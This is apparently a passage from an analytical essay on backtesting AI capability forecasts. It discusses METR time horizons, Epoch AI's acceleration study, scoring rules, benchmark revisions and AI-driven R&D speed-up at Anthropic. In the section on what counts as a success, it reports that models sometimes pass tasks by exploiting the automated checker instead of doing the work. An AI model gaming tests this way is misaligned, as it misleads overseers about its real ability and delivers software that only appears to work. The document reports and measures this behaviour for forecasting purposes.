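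The test is invalid if information from after the cutoff leaks into the forecast. Most leaks happen during refitting, when a forecaster recalculates the slope for each cutoff but keeps a break date that they could only have identified from the whole series. Leaks are harder to prevent in inputs set by judgment, because forecasters can't forget what has happened since the cutoff. The best substitute for a new judgment is a value that somebody published before the cutoff.

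Revised data can also leak later information into a backtest. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 137 minutes, as *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted at the time. METR later put it at 214 minutes, using a larger set of tasks. A strict backtest from August 2025 would start from the 137-minute estimate.

Withholding data at random is a good way to check a measurement, but it tells us much less about a trend, because the model being tested has usually been fitted to results from later than the ones it has to predict. The four-curve comparison described earlier left out one task result at a time. Nguyen and Fithian used cross-validation, which also withholds part of the data, to show that their re-estimated horizons predict better.

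### Scoring the errors

Horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to count errors in doublings:

error = log₂(predicted horizon ÷ observed horizon)

Measured in doublings, a forecast of 6 hours for a model that reaches 12 hours has an error of −1, and a forecast of 24 hours has an error of +1. In hours, the second miss would look twice as bad as the first. Multiplying the error by the forecast's doubling time converts it to calendar time, so a forecaster who expects a doubling every 7 months and is one doubling too low has predicted the model's arrival 7 months too late. For an index such as the ECI, errors can be measured in points. Percentage scores need more care, since no curve can miss by much once every score is near 100%.

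An average error of one doubling means little until one knows how a simple rule would have done. The usual comparison is

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast ÷ mean squared error of the baseline)

A forecast with a skill of 0 is no better than the baseline, and one with negative skill is worse. The baseline should be hard to beat. While AI is improving quickly, almost any rising curve beats the assumption that today's record will stand, so a better baseline assumes that the latest growth rate will continue.

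Forecasters who publish a range also need a score for the range. A scoring rule is *proper* if they get the best expected score by stating what they actually believe. The simplest proper rule is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. If the forecast is a bell curve in doublings with standard deviation s, the score is

log score = −ln(s√(2π)) − error² ÷ (2s²)

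Suppose the centre of the forecast was 0.87 doublings too low. The score is then −3.9 with s at 0.3, −1.3 with s at 1, and −2.1 with s at 3. The overconfident first forecast scores worst, but the third also loses points for being vague. Another proper rule, the continuous ranked probability score, can compare a range with a point forecast because it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. Lower scores are better under this rule, and the point forecast scores 0.87 while the bell curve with s at 1 scores 0.52.

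Another check is to count how often outcomes fall inside the stated intervals. An 80% interval should contain about 80% of them, but telling 80% from 60% takes many independent tests, and the rounds of a backtest are not independent. Twelve monthly cutoffs with a one-year horizon have heavily overlapping forecast periods, so they provide much less evidence than twelve independent tests.

### An early backtest of benchmark scores

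In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a backtest of this kind on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

The comparison covered six methods. Two fitted an S-shaped curve directly from training compute or release date to the benchmark score. The other four first used a straight line to predict an intermediate measure of general ability, then used an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from that measure. The intermediate measure was either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or a combined score, the single weighted sum that captures most of the variation across benchmarks. The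 table gives the typical error on the best models of each period, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the combined score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The direct methods have two fitted parameters and the others have four. The extra step improved the forecast in three cases and made it much worse in the fourth, and nobody could have learned this from in-sample fit. With the direct fit to release date as the baseline, the best method has a skill of about 0.57. But Pimpale and colleagues scored only frontier models and warned that so few points make the errors noisy, so the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 may not be meaningful.

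They then used the second-best method because Elo ratings were available for nearly all the leading models. For January 2026 they predicted a score of 54% on SWE-bench Verified for models in a simple setup and 87% for the best setups. The backtest offers little support for the difference between those numbers, because it covered benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, on which models did not work as agents with tools. The setup made a large difference on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones. How much effort developers will put into a setup is a free term that the backtest did not test. It also did not test the forecast's assumed ceiling of 1.67 for RE-Bench, which was lower than any value tried for AI 2027.

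### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A larger study asked whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, ran expanding windows on four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems

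It fitted eight curves to each series. The slowest was a single straight line. Another consisted of two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, so that both the level and the slope could change when reasoning models appeared. A third could break once, at a date chosen by BIC, or stay straight. The other five bent upwards, each more strongly than the one before: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. The METR series was already in logarithms, so fitting an exponential to it means that the growth rate of the horizon itself grows exponentially.

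The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML. After each round, Epoch AI added one more observation to the window. It computed errors for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, having chosen the 6-month horizon beforehand as the main measure. Without that choice, a forecaster could look at all five results and pick the horizon that favoured a preferred curve.

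It also prepared the data in four ways. One kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records to daily values so that a burst of releases would not count too heavily. One of these held the last record flat until the next, and the other drew a line between them. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

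Finally, Epoch AI checked whether a curve's win depended on a few data points. It dropped one observation at a time, or a consecutive tenth of the days for the daily series, and recalculated the ranking each time. The set of best performers included any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this method as approximate and not a formal test.

The two separate lines did best across the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward-bending curves also did well on each measure, so the study could not determine a growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

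The WeirdML result has at least two possible explanations. The speed-up may be confined to the work that companies train for, mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their recent training on such conditions. A real break could also easily have gone unnoticed, because the WeirdML series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

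### A split that nobody had drawn yet

Epoch AI's study is good evidence that progress on three measures was faster than a straight line from 2023 would predict. That conclusion doesn't depend on the reasoning split, because other rising curves also did better than the line. The three results are not fully independent evidence, since mostly the same models produced them.

The better result for the two separate lines is much weaker evidence about forecasting. In June 2024, three months before o1-preview, there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to. The first one provided only one point, which can't determine a slope. No forecaster could have used this curve to predict the jump, and the acceleration was already under way by the time anyone could measure the new slope.

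Epoch AI's analysts chose the dividing line because they had seen the later data, so every round of the test relies on a category taken from the end of the series, even though the slopes are fitted only to earlier data. They acknowledge that the line isn't clean, because companies also began spending more compute on each answer and doing more reinforcement learning after pre-training over the same few months. Any of these changes could have defined the category. In early 2024 a forecaster might just as reasonably have split the series by whether a model could process images, but none of the eight curves uses that split.

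The curve with one possible break is closer to a fair test, because the forecaster uses BIC to look for a break in only the data before the cutoff. This method can detect a change only after it appears in the results of several models. To test the idea behind the split, a forecaster would have to state a rule, such as "start a new line whenever companies adopt a new training method", and apply it to the whole history, counting each method that did not change the trend as a false alarm against the rule.

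The forecast's future accuracy depends on how long the reasoning line holds. The backtest can't be used to estimate this because it contains one switch to a new line and no switch away from the reasoning line.

### From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6

A small example shows how easily a forecast can seem to pass. Start from GPT-5's 214 minutes on 7 August 2025 and predict the best horizon 182 days later, in early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The formula is

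predicted horizon = 214 minutes × 2^(182 ÷ doubling time in days)

There are three candidate doubling times. The longest, 207 days, is close to METR's original long-run trend of 7 months. The other two, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, come from the re-estimate that METR (2026) published in January. METR estimates that Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours.

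| Doubling time | Prediction | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 6.6 hours | −0.87 |
| 131 days | 9.3 hours | −0.36 |
| 89 days | 14.7 hours | +0.29 |

The fastest rate comes closest, and it is tempting to conclude that the post-2024 trend passed its test while the long-run trend failed.

However, the forecaster did not have the two faster rates in August 2025. METR estimated them in January 2026 from data that included models released after GPT-5, such as Claude Opus 4.5 from November, so the rates already reflected part of the rise that the forecast was supposed to predict. A forecaster using only the data available in August could still have expected fast growth. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, METR suggested in its original report that horizons might have been doubling every 3 to 5 months since 2024, based on six models. From 214 minutes,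 that range gives 8 to 14 hours. The outcome was therefore foreseeable, but the evidence available at the time did not favour a doubling time of 89 days over one of 150.

The test avoids this leak if it starts when the period covered by the rates ends. With a cutoff at the end of January 2026, the starting point is Opus 4.5, released 73 days before Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists the values in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes.

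| Doubling time | 50% horizon (error) | 80% horizon (error) |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 6.3 hours (−0.94) | 63 minutes (−0.16) |
| 131 days | 7.2 hours (−0.74) | 72 minutes (+0.04) |
| 89 days | 8.7 hours (−0.47) | 87 minutes (+0.31) |
| METR's estimate | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

At 50% reliability, all three forecasts are too low. At 80%, the middle forecast is almost exact and the fastest is the least accurate. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* had noticed that Opus 4.6 sits on the straight line through earlier models in the 80% plot, and others took this as a sign that noise had inflated the 50% figure.

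### What the interval allows

The example also wrongly treats 12 hours as a fact. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as about 5 to 66 hours, and Metavert gives 5.3 to 60.6 hours from the current file. The current interval spans 3.5 doublings. The three predictions from GPT-5 all lie inside it and span only 1.2 doublings.

The central estimate has also changed. METR first reported about 14.5 hours, close to the 89-day forecast of 14.7. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have produced an estimate of 8 or 20 hours instead. The 131-day forecast would have been closest if the estimate were 8 hours, and the 89-day forecast if it were 20.

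The result also depends on which model counts as the outcome. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same month, with a horizon of about 6.4 hours, very near the 207-day prediction. A forecast of the frontier is about the best model, so it should be tested against Opus 4.6. But picking the best model again favours lucky scores, which makes fast trends look slightly more accurate than they should.

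Repeating the test with the next record helps somewhat. METR's file lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at about 17.4 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55.1. Eight months of growth from GPT-5 gives 8.0 hours at the slowest rate, 12.9 at the middle one and 23.7 at the fastest. The slowest forecast now falls just below the interval. The middle forecast is too low and the fastest too high, each by about 0.4 doublings. Together, the two results are modest evidence that the long-run rate had become too slow, but no evidence about which of the faster rates is right. METR's current fit since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, but testing that rate requires models that were not used in the fit.

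One can work out beforehand how long such a test has to run. Forecasts with doubling times of 131 and 89 days diverge by one doubling every 278 days, or about nine months. METR's estimates usually have an error of a factor of two in each direction, so a single result can't rule out either forecast sooner than that. Starting from GPT-5, the forecasts would by then predict about 16 and 31 hours, so they become distinguishable at about the point where METR's current tasks stop giving reliable values. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

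### How wide an honest interval has to be

If one series is too short to show how large a trend forecast's errors usually are, forecasts for other technologies can help. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple rule on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and DNA sequencing. The rule assumes that the logarithm of the cost will keep changing at its recent average yearly rate. They applied it at every possible past date, using the previous five yearly changes, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

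Their model is a random walk with drift. Every year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount μ plus a random shock, and the shocks have standard deviation K. A forecast t steps ahead, based on m past steps, then has two sources of error:

error = t × (true μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next t shocks

The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to tK². The estimated μ is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the mistake by t multiplies its variance by t². The total is

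variance of the error = K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term would remain even if one knew the trend perfectly. The second comes from estimating the trend from a short record, and it exceeds the first when t is greater than m, meaning the forecast covers more steps than the past data. Having to estimate K as well multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3) and replaces the normal distribution with the wider Student t distribution. With six past steps, this factor is 1.67.

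An ordinary regression line gives much narrower intervals than a random walk because it treats each deviation as temporary. If one model lands above the line, the regression predicts that the next will be back on the line, while a random walk starts its next forecast from the higher level. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecasts costs better on average, especially at short range. They also cite studies in which intervals based on in-sample errors were too narrow.

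Applying the formula to time horizons requires a value for K. Among the 53 technologies, those that improve faster also improve less steadily. K is about half the yearly improvement for transistors and hard disks, and about equal to it for DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53. Half the yearly improvement is therefore a low estimate of K for time horizons. The six horizons that Lee lists, from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, give a ratio of K to yearly improvement of about 0.6 if GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022. With a doubling time of 207 days, the horizon grows by 1.76 doublings a year, so half of that gives a K of about 0.88. The next table uses this value and assumes six yearly steps of past data.

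| Years ahead | t + t²/m | Expected growth, in doublings | 80% interval, either side | As a factor, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 9.17 | 8.8 | 3.9 | 15 |

At the trend rate, 2.8 doublings take about 1.6 years. An 80% interval for a forecast that extends METR's trend three years ahead should therefore reach roughly a year and a half in each direction, not counting uncertainty about the tasks or the shape of the curve.

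Published intervals are often narrower than the formula's. The straight-line fit in the four-curve comparison put a one-month horizon in September 2028, with a 95% interval 14 months wide. For a milestone two and a half years away, the formula gives about 2.4 years on each side. Another forecaster, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), had given a median of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. That range covers 1.4 doublings, while the formula gives about 1.8 over a year.

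The same arithmetic changes how the GPT-5 example should be judged. Half a year ahead, the 80% interval around the 207-day forecast runs from 3.4 to 12.7 hours. Opus 4.6's 12 hours falls inside it, so even the forecast with the largest error passes the test if its author stated a range that reflected the forecast's uncertainty.

There are three reasons to treat these widths as a minimum. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tend to persist, so a cost that falls unusually fast one year is likely to do so again the next. Their extended formula allows for this with a parameter θ, and setting θ to 0.5 would widen the three-year interval by about 22%. They also began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which to drop, and extending an early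 decline would probably have produced the largest errors for those technologies. Finally, the formula assumes that the underlying rate stays constant, so it doesn't allow for compute growth slowing down or AI speeding up its own development.

A forecaster with good outside information, such as firm plans for new data centres, might reasonably claim a narrower interval. Farmer and Lafond expected methods that use extra data to outperform theirs. But to support the claim, the forecaster would need a backtest in which the narrower intervals contained the outcomes as often as stated and the forecast did better than extending the past trend.

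## Checking for changes in the yardstick

The backtests above treated each observed horizon as a fact, but it depends on how METR chooses tasks, fits a curve to the results and defines success. METR has changed some of these choices after forecasters had published their forecasts. The measured outcome can therefore contain a free term, as the forecast can, and a forecaster who can choose afterwards which version of the outcome to use has much the same freedom as one who can still adjust the forecast curve.

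### A new set of tasks

METR calls its original horizons Time Horizon 1.0. In January 2026 it introduced the current ones, Time Horizon 1.1, which use the same method but a larger set of tasks. Metavert reports that the number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

The switch lowered some horizons and raised others. METR's estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 9 minutes to 4, while its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released two years later, rose from 2 hours 53 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes. Neither model had changed, but the doubling time given by a line through the two fell from about 174 days to 126. This pair is an extreme case. If the line starts from the original March 2023 GPT-4 instead, the doubling time falls from about 192 days to 167.

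Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence up to 12 August, estimated this stretching for seven models that have horizons on both versions. The equation was

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

The intercept, α, multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time alone. The slope, β, changes the doubling time. If the old horizon doubles every T days, its logarithm rises by 1/T a day, so the logarithm of the new horizon rises by β/T a day, and

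new doubling time = T ÷ β

Costa's estimate of β was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling time of 207 days on the old version therefore becomes about 172 days on the new one, or 149 to 203 days across the interval. For a milestone ten doublings away, the central estimate shortens the forecast time from 5.7 years to 4.7.

When Costa left out each of the seven models in turn, the slope ranged from 1.126 to 1.275, so the result doesn't depend on any single model. But with only seven models, there is an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 1 only if the slope differs by about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models measured on both versions. The regression also treats the old horizons as exact. Independent errors in them would make the estimated slope too low, but the errors in the two versions are probably not independent, because the versions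 share many tasks. We can't tell from a slope above 1 which version is better, but the new one has more long tasks, which is a good reason to prefer it for recent models.

The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* reports growth of about 10× a year under version 1.1, compared with about 3× before 2024. Using Costa's slope, 10× would be equivalent to 6.7× on the old version (5.2× to 9.5×). Most of the acceleration would remain, but a forecaster who compared a new growth rate with an old one would overstate it. Any trend line that goes back to 2019 carries this risk because METR has published no version 1.1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the line has to combine the two versions.

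The choice of scale matters even more when one benchmark replaces another. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 with both scores in log-odds and 1.984 with both in plain logarithms. Depending on the scale, an analyst could report that the new test left the pace of progress unchanged or that it doubled the pace.

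The audit also shows how little evidence there is for forecasts that link horizons to compute. Of 62 selected systems, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR horizon, but only seven have both. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but none has a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 lack a compute estimate, including every one from 2026. A forecaster who fits a line to the seven systems with both can't assume that the others are similar, because companies decide what to disclose.

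### A corrected fit

The March 2026 curve-fitting correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 0.27 doublings, or about five weeks of progress at a doubling time of 129 days. But METR's estimate of its 80% horizon rose from 63 minutes to 70.

How much such a correction changes a trend depends on the length of the series. If the last horizon falls by 20%, or 0.32 doublings, and the first stays put, the doubling time is multiplied by

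n ÷ (n − 0.32)

where n is the number of doublings in the series before the correction. With eight doublings, the doubling time gets 4% longer, and with two, it gets 19% longer. Claims about a recent acceleration usually rest on the short series.

METR was right to fix the mistake, but a forecaster who cited the higher figure in February as confirmation of a forecast would be wrong to dismiss the lower one in March as noise.

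### What counts as a success

A far larger difference came from how METR scored cheating. A computer checks the answers to METR's tasks, so a model can sometimes pass by exploiting the checker instead of doing the work. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored such attempts.

Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures gives the lowest horizon, counting them as successes gives the highest, and leaving them out gives something in between. Counting them as failures makes sense because software that only appears to work is useless to the user, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out avoids that problem only if models cheat equally often on easy and hard tasks, and they probably cheat more on tasks they can't do. Counting them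 as successes is the hardest to defend in a forecast of useful work.

The highest figure is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about 19 months of progress at 129 days per doubling. The table projects GPT-5's 214-minute horizon forward ten months, to June 2026, at the three rates used earlier. It shows each forecast's error, in doublings, against the three results.

| Doubling time | Prediction | If Sol is at 11.3 hours | If at 71 hours | If above 270 hours |
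|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 9.9 hours | −0.2 | −2.8 | −4.8 or worse |
| 131 days | 17.8 hours | +0.7 | −2.0 | −3.9 or worse |
| 89 days | 38 hours | +1.8 | −0.9 | −2.8 or worse |

The slowest forecast is nearly exact under the strictest scoring rule, and the fastest is closest under the other two. The two higher figures are also far above 16 hours, the point at which METR stops trusting its tasks, so they depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. The comparison would have given a forecaster a result, though a noisy one, if they had named the scoring rule beforehand, but anyone who names it now can choose which forecast wins.

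### Whether human time measures difficulty

Even with the tasks and the scoring settled, the horizon depends on a statistical model. Nguyen and Fithian, whose paper appeared in October 2026, write METR's standard model for the probability p that a given AI system completes a task of human length t as

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

METR estimates a and b separately for each system. The right-hand side equals zero at the 50% horizon and ln 4, or 1.39, at the 80% horizon, so the two horizons are 1.39/b doublings apart. The gap is about 3.4 doublings for Opus 4.6 and about 2.5 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so METR's fits give the two systems different slopes.

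A METR research note tried giving every system the same b, which makes this gap the same for all of them. That would change at least one of the two horizons for Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian found that this simpler version predicted withheld results better than METR's standard model on all but one of 12 measures. Their own models, which also let difficulty rise unevenly with human time, predicted even better.

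They treat the use of human time as a hypothesis to check. METR usually has about four people attempt a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model then splits a task's difficulty for AI into three parts:

difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + effect of the task's family + effect of the task itself

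If human time measured difficulty perfectly, the last two parts would be zero and f would be a straight line. In the fit, human time is quite informative about difficulty overall, except in the nearly flat stretch described earlier. The time horizon is therefore reasonable for ranking systems but less reliable for measuring how much one improves on another. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing plots of the relationship between human time and difficulty alongside the horizons, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

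### METR's November update

METR added such tasks in its update of 20 November 2026, in which Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR again scored difficulty by the time people needed, but added tasks it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones.

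Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse at work that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks let the suite measure more capable models, but they also worsen the measurement problem named in the update's title. A task that would take a person weeks is expensive to time, so METR has to rely more on estimated lengths. If those estimates are twice the true lengths, a model that passes the tasks gets a horizon about one doubling too high. Open-ended tasks need human judges, and a panel's standard for "useful" can change between rounds. A result of zero useful designs is also a poor basis for a trend, because a model that almost meets the judges' standard scores the same as one that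 falls far short.

Forecasts made on version 1.1 now need a link to the new measurements, and Costa's figure of 31 common models suggests roughly how many a precise link would require. Mistakes about versions are easy to find. For example, Newsroom America attributes a doubling time of four months to the original plot, but METR's original long-run figure was seven months, and four is close to its later estimates.

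### From benchmark to real work

METR has never claimed that its tasks are a fair sample of real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few have tight resource limits or penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong if the differences shorten AI's time horizons on real work by a constant factor, because those horizons would still grow at the same rate. Until recently, nobody outside the AI companies had data on whether the factor is constant.

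In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the 80% horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He based this on OpenAI's published monthly success rates for its coding agents on internal research tasks of different lengths, and on a similar chart from Google for a single period. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

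For the benchmark estimates, he used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. These were 33 times OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times Google's, and the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the extrapolated METR trend implied.

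Part of the gap comes from units. METR measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect its own researchers' speed, the same job would count as shorter, and a full tenfold difference would reduce the gap from 33 to 3.3. Another part comes from extrapolating the ECI rule beyond what METR measured. Naam gives METR's own 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview as 4 hours, 15 times the OpenAI figure, although this compares a spring model with autumn work.

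The best reply to the claim about growth uses OpenAI's own numbers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026 edition) reports that estimated success without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. One can estimate the horizons for each month by placing each range at its geometric mean (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing an S-shaped curve like METR's through the two points.

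| | March | October | Growth in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 1.4 |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.4 |

At 50% success, the real-work horizon doubled in about five months, between METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and its current one of just over four. At 80%, it barely moved, as Naam found. The 80% estimates are rough because they lie far below the two ranges used to draw the curve. Still, both results can be true of the same agents, which now complete many long tasks they used to fail but still fail too many short ones.

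This reply is a better defense of forecasts of the 50% horizon than of AI 2027, whose time-horizon model used an 80% success rate. Naam was entitled to judge that forecast at 80%. His comparison with the METR trend is more open to dispute, since the result depends on the success rate.

The yardstick also changes in data from real work. OpenAI revised its method between its September and November reports. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models, so the average depends on which tasks researchers give them. With equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the success rate would be 52%. If researchers came to trust the agents more and the harder kind grew to three-quarters of the tasks, the rate would fall to 38.5% even though the agents had not become worse. If real-work success rises slowly,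 such a shift could be part of the reason, but OpenAI's overall figures don't show how large any such shift was.

### A factor that can rescue any forecast

A forecaster can convert a benchmark horizon into a real one by dividing it by a gap factor, g:

real horizon = benchmark horizon ÷ g

Once the real horizon is known, a forecaster can make the error zero by setting g to the ratio between the real horizon and the benchmark forecast, whatever that forecast was. A critic can reject the same forecast by insisting that g is 1. The table shows when agents would reach 80% success on real tasks that take a month (167 working hours) if the benchmark horizon doubles every 129 days. It starts from Naam's OpenAI comparison, which has a benchmark horizon of 8.8 hours and a real one of 16 minutes.

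| Gap factor | Error today, in doublings | Years until a one-month real task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 too high | 1.5 |
| 10, constant | 1.7 too high | 2.7 |
| 33, constant | 0 | 3.3 |
| 33 now, and growing because the real horizon doubles only every 207 days | 0 | 5.3 |

The last two rows match today's data equally well, but their forecasts differ by two years. One comparison is enough to determine the size of the gap, but measuring its growth requires at least two comparisons by the same method. Here g is a residual like any other.

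A forecaster can claim credit for a gap factor stated in advance. Lifland, for example, published a factor of 20 in April 2025. If it applied to today's much shorter tasks, it would reduce a hundredfold miss to a fivefold one, or 2.3 doublings. That reduction counts in his favor because he chose the 20 before OpenAI published anything, but raising it to 100 now would not.

Forecasters should therefore fix the yardstick before the outcome is known. They should name the version of the benchmark and of the analysis code, the success rate, the treatment of cheating, and any conversion to real work, including whether they expect the gap to grow. They should also say what they will do if the benchmark's owner retires that version, such as converting the new scores using models measured on both versions. If nobody settled these choices in time, whoever judges the forecast should report the result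 under each reasonable choice, as in the table for GPT-5.6 Sol, and should not count the forecast as a success if it passes under only one.

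## Attributing a speed-up to AI by ruling out other causes

If growth speeds up even on a fixed yardstick, a forecaster has to work out why, because the cause determines how long the faster growth is likely to last. One common argument is that AI is speeding up its own development, because progress has sped up while training compute has grown no faster than before. This is growth accounting again, with the residual named "AI" instead of "technical change", so the strength of the argument depends on how thoroughly other causes have been ruled out.

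METR carried out such a search inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

### METR's access and conclusions

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took about two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

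*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of the data it could use. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in separate domains, records of improving algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

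METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing all the evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, and Bot Mutiny gives its guess as about 80%.

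Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

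### Separating measurement from judgment

These findings have different statuses, as the inputs to AI 2027 did.

| Finding | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are growing 1.9 times as fast (1.5 to 2.8) | AECI scores, including unreleased models | Fitted to measured scores |
| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Anthropic's internal compute data | METR's conclusion from measurements |
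| Capabilities are improving about twice as fast (1.3 to 3) | All the evidence, public and redacted | Judged |
| AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration | All the evidence, public and redacted | Judged |
| Staff with the best internal model are about 12 times as productive | Informal polls on Slack | Self-reported |
| No major bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | Internal data and interviews | Judged, without confidence |

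AI's contribution is the extra progress multiplied by the share of it that AI caused, and both numbers are uncertain. If Anthropic now progresses at 1.9 times its old rate, the extra progress is 0.9 of the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72. With the same 80% share, AI contributes only 0.24 if the true speed-up is 1.3 times, and 1.6 if it is 3 times. The 80% is also a guess, so the range for AI's contribution should be wider than 0.24 to 1.6.

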